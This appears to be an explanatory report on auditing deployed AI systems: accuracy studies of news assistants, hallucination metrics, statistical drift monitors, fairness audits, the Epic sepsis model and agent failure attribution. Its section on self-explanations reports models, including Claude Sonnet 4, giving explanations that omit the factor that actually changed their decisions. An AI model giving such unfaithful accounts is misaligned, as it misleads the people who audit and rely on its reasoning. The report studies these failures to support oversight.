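The EBU and BBC study is among the largest in which people checked the answers. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not choose them to provoke mistakes. Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The 271 journalists who graded the answers did not know which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy and sourcing separately, and counted an inaccuracy as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

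| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, excluding quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All 2,709 answers | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the smallest share of significant factual errors, though its lead over Perplexity was within the margin of error. An auditor who checked only the facts might therefore have ranked Gemini first, even though it would have come last on whether its sources supported its answers.

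The headline figure of 45% covers more than hallucinations. It also includes answers that lacked context, a significant problem in 14% of cases, and answers that presented opinion as fact. The closest figure to the rate of false answers is 20%, which combines factual errors and inaccurate quotations. Results also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

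The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's samples, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that 14-point drop, which has a margin of error of about 8 points, but it could easily explain the fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. The comparison over time is rough because the questions differed between the rounds, and the first round used paid versions of three assistants while the second used free ones.

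Human review has its own limits. The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they were grading products that compete with them for audiences and use their journalism. Their quality checks focused on issues that a journalist had already marked as significant, so they were better suited to removing mistaken criticisms than to finding missed errors. The work was also slow enough that ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 by the time the report came out in October 2025.

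The EBU (2025) called independent monitoring essential and said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In 2026 NPR, one of the 22 broadcasters, ran a different test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says they put 30 questions built on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results do not show that assistants have improved since the EBU and BBC study, because resisting a false premise is a different task from answering an ordinary question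 about the news.

### Why published hallucination rates differ

In late 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, was about 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. It is tempting to read this as one false answer in 25. But the test defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

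The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a fully correct answer. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Since only 21% were not fully correct, its hallucination rate by the test's definition is more than half. According to Voss, Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That means it got at most about 2.3% of all questions wrong, but it may also have left many more unanswered. The better model for the insurer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

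Results also depend on the questions asked. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) drew its original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics. The later version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. Vectara tests a different task, summarising a supplied article. Voss reports that on this test in July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 3.3%, compared with 5% for Mistral's model and 7% for GPT-5.4.

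Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the default model behind Gemini in the EBU and BBC study, where 14% of answers had significant factual errors and 72% had significant sourcing problems. Those figures are higher than 3.3% partly because the assistant had to find its own sources on the web, and partly because the broadcasters had journalists judge answers on several criteria, while Vectara used software.

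Tests also differ in whether they count false claims or answers that contain one. If an average answer contains three claims and 1% of claims are false, independently of one another, the same system has an error rate of 1% by the first measure and about 3% by the second. Some tests also take severity into account. In Artificial Analysis's 120-task test of legal work, an otherwise perfect document earns no credit if it contains a material hallucination, but a trivial error doesn't necessarily have that effect.

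Because none of these rates measures how often the insurer's own chatbot is wrong, the auditor has to grade a random sample of the chatbot's real answers and state what counted as an error.

### What reviewers do with the flags

Suppose 3% of the chatbot's 10,000 daily answers are hallucinated, and the auditor runs a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers.

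| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Sound | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 725 flags, or 33%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags a fairly small share of sound answers, but there are so many sound answers that mistaken flags outnumber correct ones by about two to one.

The detector is still useful. At a minute per answer, reviewers could read the 725 flagged answers in about 12 hours, instead of the 167 hours needed for all 10,000, and find up to four-fifths of the hallucinations. But with two mistaken flags for every correct one, they would spend most of their time on sound answers and may start dismissing flags too quickly. Because most flags are mistaken, the insurer should not block or correct every flagged answer automatically.

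Reducing mistaken flags helps reviewers more than catching more hallucinations does. Catching 95% of hallucinations instead of 80% would raise the share of correct flags only from 33% to 37%. Cutting wrong flags from 5% of sound answers to 1%, with the catch rate still at 80%, would raise the share to 71%. The share falls as the chatbot hallucinates less. If only 1% of answers were hallucinated, just 80 of the original detector's 575 flags would be correct, or 14%.

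The number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of hallucinations. Here the detector flags 7.25% of answers, more than twice the true rate. An auditor who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-flag rate) = (7.25% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 3%

The correction depends heavily on knowing the detector's error rates accurately. If the detector flags 6% of sound answers but the auditor assumes 5%, the auditor will report a hallucination rate of 3% when the true rate is about 1.7%. The detector's error rates can also change when customers start asking about something new, so reviewers need to keep measuring those rates on freshly graded answers.

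Reviewers should also read some answers that the detector did not flag. The 60 missed hallucinations are among 9,275 such answers, so a random sample of 200 would miss all of them about 27% of the time. The auditor would need to read about 1,550 to expect to find ten. It can improve its chances by reading more answers on subjects where the insurer recently changed its terms, because misses may cluster there. If all 60 came from the same outdated document, the detector could catch 80% of hallucinations overall and still miss every customer misled by it.

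## When should a live monitor raise an alarm?

The auditor of the insurer's chatbot checks a sample of answers every day and must decide how many errors should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches a real change sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the chatbot normally gets 3% of its answers wrong and the rate doubles to 6%. At 10,000 answers a day, each day of delay adds 300 wrong answers to the usual 300.

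Statisticians measure how prone a monitor is to false alarms by its average run length, the average time it runs on an unchanged system before its first alarm. They measure how slowly it catches real changes by its detection delay, the average time from a change to the alarm. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use both to judge monitors in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. Moving the alarm threshold improves one measure but worsens the other. To improve both, the auditor has to check more answers or use a better test.

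### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

If the auditor runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level every day on an unchanged chatbot, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, assuming the days are independent. Over a year, the auditor should expect about 18 false alarms. If the chatbot also has two real problems that year and the test catches both, about nine in ten alarms will be false.

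Rerunning a test each time a new result arrives can cause many false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied a test that software teams commonly rerun this way on recent data. At the 5% significance level, it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

The auditor could make each test stricter than the last. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) tests a version that halves the permitted false-alarm rate with every batch of data, which keeps the total below 5%. But by the tenth batch the permitted rate is about 0.005%, so only a very large change would trigger the alarm. In the paper's experiments, this approach was usually slower than the betting method described below.

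### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a process has gone wrong. The simplest kind plots each day's error rate and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations above normal. For 200 checked answers a day and a normal error rate of 3%, the limit is

0.03 + 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200) ≈ 6.6%

The alarm therefore goes off at 14 errors, the number the auditor found on the Tuesday when the chatbot was using the old travel terms. An unchanged chatbot has about a 0.3% chance of setting it off on any one day, which means roughly one false alarm every 320 days. How quickly the chart catches a real change depends on the size of the change.

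| New error rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 32 days |
| 6% | 32% | 3 days |
| 10% | 94% | 1 day |

The chart is slow to catch small changes because it uses only one day's data at a time, so a run of slightly bad days never adds up to an alarm. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence over time and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as a case of the same problem. Researchers now apply these charts to AI systems. For example, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM and several related methods to monitor long conversations for declining quality.

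Someone still has to choose the threshold, usually by running the chart on data from when the system was working normally. Even a carefully set chart can miss subtle changes. Li calibrated a relative of CUSUM on such data, and it kept false alarms within its limit but detected a real change in only 8% of runs.

### Testing by betting

A newer approach measures the evidence by an imaginary gambler's winnings. She starts with £1 and, before the auditor checks each answer, bets that the chatbot's error rate has risen. The auditor sets the odds so that the gambler can't expect to make money if the rate is still 3%. If she makes a lot of money anyway, the rate has probably risen.

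To test a rate of 3% against 6%, the auditor multiplies her wealth after each answer by how much likelier that result is at 6% than at 3%. An error multiplies it by 0.06 ÷ 0.03, which is 2. A sound answer multiplies it by 0.94 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.969. If the true rate is 3%, the average multiplier is

0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × (0.94 ÷ 0.97) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1

so the game is fair. A result called Ville's inequality, which Chugg and colleagues use for their fairness tests, limits how lucky she can get. In a fair game, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore look at her wealth after every answer, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm at £20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

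The table shows what a day's 200 answers do to her wealth.

| Errors in 200 answers | Her wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 6 (3%) | 0.14 |
| 9 (4.5%) | 1.3 |
| 12 (6%) | 11 |
| 14 (7%) | 47 |

If the rate has doubled, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by 0.06 × ln 2 + 0.94 × ln(0.94 ÷ 0.97), or about 0.012 per answer. To reach £20, it must grow by ln 20, or about 3. The alarm therefore takes roughly 250 checked answers on average, a little over a day's work.

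That calculation assumes the rate had already doubled when the betting began. While the chatbot works normally, the gambler steadily loses money. After five normal days, her £1 has typically shrunk to about £0.00006. If the rate doubled then, she would need about 1,050 answers to reach £20.

A betting version of CUSUM fixes this by topping her wealth up to £1 whenever it falls below that. But the top-ups give her endless new chances of a lucky streak, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Zhou and colleagues explain that an alarm at £10,000 instead guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 answers, or 50 days at 200 a day. In this example, false alarms would be far rarer than that guarantee requires. Raising the threshold from £20 to £10,000 only triples the delay, to about 760 answers, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

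The bet also has to suit the change. If the error rate rises only to 4%, a gambler betting on 6% still tends to lose money, and the alarm may never go off. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust the size of each bet according to earlier results. Zhou and colleagues also let the gambler learn what to bet on, since an auditor may not know in advance how a system will change. They tested this on three real datasets, including one from an AI tool that drafts medical notes. Their adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate, and needed as few as 30 examples of normal operation to keep false alarms under control.

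### Sequential tests for fairness

Chugg and colleagues developed their method to audit the fairness of systems in use. For the résumé model, the auditor would take the next man and the next woman to apply, count a selection as 1 and a rejection as 0, and multiply the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ × (the man's result − the woman's result)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which she chooses before seeing the results. If λ is 0.2, her wealth rises by 20% when the model selects only the man, falls by 20% when it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. A negative λ is a bet that the model favours women. If the model selects men and women at equal rates, she can't expect to gain.

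The number of pairs an auditor needs grows roughly with 1 ÷ (gap)², so halving the gap at least quadruples the wait. If she is willing to tolerate small gaps, the number depends instead on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. A six-point gap with a five-point tolerance is about as hard to establish as a one-point gap with no tolerance.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) measured this difficulty for an outsider who can only query a model. It applied a related sequential test to models that predict income, allowing a gap of up to five percentage points between men and women. When the true gap was about 17 points, the auditor needed about 200 queries on average. At about nine points, the auditor needed around 2,400, and between a quarter and a third of audits were still undecided when the queries ran out. When the auditor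 could see the model's internal scores and not only its decisions, the 2,400 fell to about 700, although a gap in scores is not quite the same as a gap in decisions.

The researchers also compared how often the models correctly identified high earners among men and women. The gaps were about eight points, and 70% to 80% of audits based on decisions alone ended undecided. An auditor who runs out of data while the measured gap is near the tolerance should report that the audit was undecided.

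### Drift that does no harm

Each kind of drift (a change in inputs, in behaviour, or in the link between inputs and correct answers) produces a different pattern in the monitoring data.

| What changes | Example | Can a monitor see it without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More customers ask about fallen trees after a storm | Yes, in the questions |
| Behaviour | A new prompt makes the answers shorter | Yes, in the answers |
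| The link between inputs and correct answers, usually called concept drift | The insurer rewrites a policy | No, the questions and answers may look the same as before |

A shift from questions about premiums to questions about trees does no harm if the chatbot answers both equally well. But suppose it gets 8% of storm questions wrong and 2% of all others. If storm questions rise from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 2.6% to 4.4%, although the chatbot itself has not changed. The same amount of drift toward easier questions would lower the error rate. After a drift alarm, the auditor should therefore check more answers before concluding that the chatbot has got worse.

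Monitoring tools mostly track the changes that are easiest to see. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Changes in inputs and outputs were among the properties those sources monitored most often. Concept drift, a change in which output is correct for a given input, was the least common and appeared in only two sources. An insurer could easily track many drift statistics and still miss that rewriting a policy had made some of its system's answers wrong.

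Averaging across topics can also hide a problem. Li simulated a mild decline in only one topic and found that a monitor pooling all topics never detected it, while one that tracked each topic separately did. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% with ten topics, each topic's gambler would need £200 instead of £20 to raise an alarm.

If an AI judge does the grading, a change in the judge can look like a change in the chatbot. Li addresses this by having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The chatbot cannot affect those answers, so if the judge's grades for them change, the judge has changed.

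### When the truth arrives late

So far the auditor has been able to check each answer against the policy on the same day. For many systems, the correct answer isn't known until much later. An employer may need six months to learn whether a new recruit performs well, so even a perfect statistical test of the résumé model's predictions would raise its alarm at least six months late. Of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 15 reported problems with ground truth. It may come late, never come, or be impossible to observe because someone acted on the prediction, as when the employer rejects an applicant.

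In the meantime, auditors often rely on faster substitutes. For the chatbot, these might include complaints or customers asking the same question again. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of such substitutes as an open problem, and misled customers may complain late or not at all.

A better option is to have an AI judge grade every answer and people grade a small random sample. The auditor then uses the differences between the human and AI grades on that sample to correct the overall error rate estimated from the judge's grades. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a method of this kind on a small question-answering model, and the method substantially shortened the average time to an alarm. This approach helps when human grades are scarce, but not when nobody yet knows the truth, because people must still be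 able to grade the sample.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have had more experience than most organisations with AI systems that raise alarms. In 2018 Epic, which makes medical records software, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that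 the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and that Epic disputed the study. The disagreement was partly about which patients should count as having sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise.

The pandemic had already shown that drift can sharply increase the number of alerts in a hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.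 The study did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model got worse. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, which would explain some of the increase, but nurses had more alerts to deal with whatever the cause.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the old version's at every site. The alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the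 next 12 hours. These results may also overstate the model's accuracy, because an alert can prompt doctors to order the antibiotics and tests that the researchers used to identify sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed how much the measured performance of the new version depends on whether one evaluates it by patient or by prediction. They tested it on 31,951 hospital stays without adapting it to local patients. It had an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one when they used each patient's highest relevant score. When they used its successive predictions, which is closer to what staff experience, the AUC was 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

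Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, a practice Wong and colleagues recommended in 2026. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Muting after an early false alert can block a later one that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis.

### Who acts on an alarm

Alert fatigue sets in when people get so many false or repeated alerts that they stop paying attention. Problems with thresholds and alert quality came up in 15 of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed. The auditor should group alarms that probably have the same cause. For example, one outdated document could set off separate alarms for holidays, medical cover and lost luggage on the same morning.

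The auditor can also respond in stages. It might check more answers when the gambler's wealth reaches £5, and call the insurer only at £20. If the chatbot hasn't changed, the chance of ever reaching £5 is at most 20%. Li's monitor also checks more answers as the gambler's wealth approaches the threshold. This preserves the limit on false alarms because the extra checking depends only on past results. The monitor cut the cost of grading but took longer to detect a change.

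Someone must also be responsible for responding to an alarm. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 sources reported unclear responsibilities and missing skills, which were among the most common problems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that few of the mechanisms connected what a monitor detects to a person who is accountable for it. An outside auditor cannot correct the chatbot, so the auditor's contract should specify who at the insurer must respond, by when, and who can switch the chatbot off. In the sepsis case, the University of Michigan could pause the alerts itself because it ran the system.

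There is little evidence about how well monitoring works in practice. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine reported an evaluation from live use.

### What live data the auditor needs

An auditor can't raise an alarm about data it hasn't received. If the insurer sends its logs once a month and the error rate doubles just after a delivery, the chatbot could give 9,000 additional wrong answers before the auditor sees any of them. For the chatbot, a reasonable arrangement would be:

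| Data | Purpose | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of answers, with questions and retrieved passages | Measure the error rate | Every night |
| Number of questions on each topic | Detect changes in inputs | Every night |
| Changes to the model, prompt, software and policy documents | Show when and why errors might rise | At each change |
| Complaints and corrected answers | Find errors that the sample missed | Every week |

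The auditor should draw its own sample from the complete log, because the insurer could otherwise leave out embarrassing answers. The résumé model handles only 400 applicants a month, so nightly deliveries would add little. Monthly records of applications, scores, decisions and group membership would be enough, with data on how the people hired performed added once it is known.

Outside auditors seldom get this much. Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that auditors usually have to rely on queries. Privacy is one obstacle, since customers' questions may contain medical or financial details that the insurer cannot freely pass on. The researchers who tested the sepsis model avoided this problem because they worked at hospitals and universities that already held both the model's scores and the patients' records. They were independent of Epic, but their organisations used its model, which made them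 closer to second-party assessors than to third-party auditors.

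## How can an outsider find the cause of an error?

An auditor can learn from an alarm that the chatbot is giving more wrong answers, but not why. Investigating an error involves four tasks, and an auditor can succeed at one and fail at the next. Detecting an error means establishing that an answer is wrong. Reproducing it means getting the system to make the same mistake again. Locating it means identifying the component that failed, such as a document, the search software, the prompt or the model. Explaining it means finding out why that component failed, which is often because someone changed something.

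### Tracing one wrong answer

Suppose a customer returns from six weeks abroad to find that a burst pipe has flooded her kitchen. She asks the chatbot whether she is covered, and it wrongly says yes. Her policy excludes water damage once a home has been empty for 30 days.

The auditor should start by preserving the record. This should include the whole conversation, the passages the software retrieved, the full prompt, the versions of the documents and model, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's choice of words varies. If the log holds only the question and answer, and the insurer later edits its documents, it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened.

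The auditor then reruns the question 100 times under the recorded conditions and gets the wrong answer 40 times. A single rerun would probably have produced a correct answer, and everyone might have concluded that the problem was gone. Rarer errors require more reruns. If an error occurs 2% of the time, the auditor needs about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Once the auditor can reproduce the error, it changes one component at a time and leaves the rest alone.

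| What the auditor changes | Wrong answers in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| Replaces the stored policy document with a fresh copy | 41 |
| Adds the passage containing the exclusion to the search results | 2 |
| Restores the previous prompt | 37 |
| Restores the previous model version | 12 |

The prompt probably isn't the cause, since the gap between 40 and 37 is well within the margin of error of about 13 points. Supplying the missing passage almost eliminates the error, which points to the search software. But the previous model also made the error much less often, because it more often replied that it couldn't tell. The error therefore has two causes, in the sense that removing either one makes it much rarer. The auditor should report both, because an insurer that fixes only the search will still have a model that answers confidently when it lacks the relevant passage.

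The auditor needs the insurer's records to learn why the search missed the exclusion. Suppose they show that an engineer recently cut the number of passages retrieved for each question from five to three to save money. The exclusion, which appears on a separate page of general conditions, usually ranked fourth, so the search now usually leaves it out.

If this explanation is right, the chatbot should also miss other exclusions on that page, but not those that appear beside the cover they limit. The auditor writes 50 new questions about each group and gets 18 wrong answers about the general conditions and one about the others. Restoring five passages should reduce the 18 errors to about one. New questions are important here because the insurer could correct the original answer by adding an instruction about burst pipes, without fixing the cause.

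The later steps depend heavily on the company.

| Step | What an outsider can do with only a chat window | What the company must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compare answers to its own questions with the published policy | Logs of answers to real customers |
| Reproduce | Ask the same question repeatedly | The original conversation, passages, prompt and settings |
| Locate | Vary the question and guess | A test copy of the system whose parts the auditor can replace |
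| Explain | Very little | Records of changes, and staff who can answer questions |

### Tracing a bias finding

Suppose the women's impact ratio for the résumé model falls from 0.84 to 0.69 in a month. The auditor can test several possible causes.

| Suspected cause | Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A changed threshold | Apply the old cut-off to the new scores | Scores and both cut-offs |
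| A changed applicant pool | Rescore last month's applicants, and compare the two months' qualifications | Applications from both months |
| A proxy variable, meaning a feature that stands in for group membership | Change only that feature in otherwise identical résumés | The ability to submit résumés |
| Skewed training data | Retrain the model on rebalanced data and compare | Training data and the vendor's help |

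The cut-off is worth checking early because a stricter one could explain the whole fall. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Raising the cut-off so that 10% of men pass instead of 50% would reduce the share of women who pass from 42% to 6.9%. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's would fall from 0.84 to 0.69, even though the model's scores had not changed.

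That would still not explain why women score lower on average. If adding a one-year career gap to a résumé lowers its score, and women have such gaps more often, the gap is acting as a proxy for gender. Skewed training data might explain why the model penalises gaps, for instance if it was trained on the decisions of recruiters who also penalised them.

An auditor can only test the proxies it thinks of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for proxies using only black-box access. A language model read 30 sample applications and proposed attributes that might affect decisions, and software then ran a paired test of each attribute. Across hiring, lending and university admissions, the method found that some of the seven models responded to Spanish fluency, English proficiency or formal writing, which earlier manual studies had not covered.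 About a third of the effects it reported had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so an auditor should treat its findings as leads to check. Some effects may also be legitimate, since a job can require good English.

### Failures in multi-step agents

An agent is an AI system that completes a task through a series of actions, such as searching files and running code. If the insurer let its chatbot process whole claims, a single case might take a hundred steps. Failure attribution is the search for the step that caused the error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports two measures. Step accuracy is how often a method identifies the exact step where the run went wrong. Agent accuracy is how often it identifies the right component. This is a coarser test because one component may act many times.

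The step where an agent first went wrong is hard to find because one error often leads to others. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used human labels to study where agents went wrong. In software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, so an investigator who started from the end would see no sign of trouble there.

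*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also tested how well AI models can locate such failures. The table shows the best result in each test for models without special training.

| Test | Failed runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, mixed tasks | 220 | 33.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software | 306 | 26.8% |
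| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | 541 | 32.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, science | 38 | 63.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, mixed tasks | 1,140 | 24.1% |

The insurer's present chatbot probably has runs closer in length to the science runs, which averaged about ten steps, than to those that Zhang and colleagues used, which averaged 156. Near misses can also save a human investigator a lot of reading. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of the software failures but came within three steps in 49%. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Training on human-labelled runs also helps. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained this way located first mistakes more accurately than much larger general-purpose models.

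Finding the cause of an error is difficult partly because the cause isn't always one identifiable step. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two people independently labelled the step that caused the failure in each run. They chose the same step only 40% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. Experts then reviewed the disagreements. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually.

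Researchers also define the cause of an error differently. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. Chen and colleagues blame the point at which failure became inevitable, so if a later component was supposed to catch the error and missed it, they blame that component. Suppose the insurer added a program to check the chatbot's answers, and the program let the burst-pipe answer through. Two auditors who agreed on every fact could still disagree about the cause. Under the first definition, the cause is the chatbot's error, and under the second, it is the checking program's failure to catch it.

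Chen and colleagues also measured how much the company's records help. When the investigating model saw only each component's output, it identified the right component in 54% of failures and the right step in 17%. When it also saw the inputs and system configuration, those rates rose to 66% and 30%. Letting it rerun the system raised step accuracy to 33%, which means it found the right step in only six or seven more of the 220 failures. Complete logs therefore seem a higher priority for an auditor negotiating access than the ability to rerun the system, at least when an AI model does the investigating.

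### Can a model explain its own mistake?

An auditor could ask the chatbot why it told the customer she was covered, but its fluent reply may not describe what produced the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect how a model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a practical test of a model's explanations. The researcher changes something in the input and checks whether the model's decision changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention what the researcher changed.

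A model's explanation of a decision can leave out the factor that changed it. Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications and kept the financial details the same. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the model's explanations cited religion. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have had little reason to doubt it.

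*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such failures are unsurprising because language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. But it also argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit such explanations, which would weaken both the favourable and the unfavourable results.

The favourable results mostly concern larger models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. Larger models were much more likely to propose edits that worked, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. However, a model could find edits that change its answer without being able to identify what produced the original one.

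In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested models' stated reasons more directly. Small open models chose among possible answers to factual questions, such as which of several films had a director who died later. When a model said it had ruled out an option because some fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reason seemed to matter. A second group of three models showed no clear effect. About 32% of the specific reasons were wrong because the supposedly missing fact was already there.

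The auditor should therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. If the résumé model's stated reason for rejecting a woman is that she lacks management experience, the auditor can add that experience to her résumé and resubmit it. If the model still rejects her, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

### How Anthropic traced three faults

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. It found three faults, all in the systems that run the models.

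| Fault | Main effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Software sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long inputs | Worse answers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix began on 4 September |
| A server setting sometimes made very unlikely words or characters probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
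| A fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | Worse answers | Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 |

The misdirected requests made up only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 traffic at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased the number, and at the peak two days later the problem affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Some people suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality to save money. Willison (2025) noted that the company addressed this accusation in its status notice. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality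 because of demand or server load.

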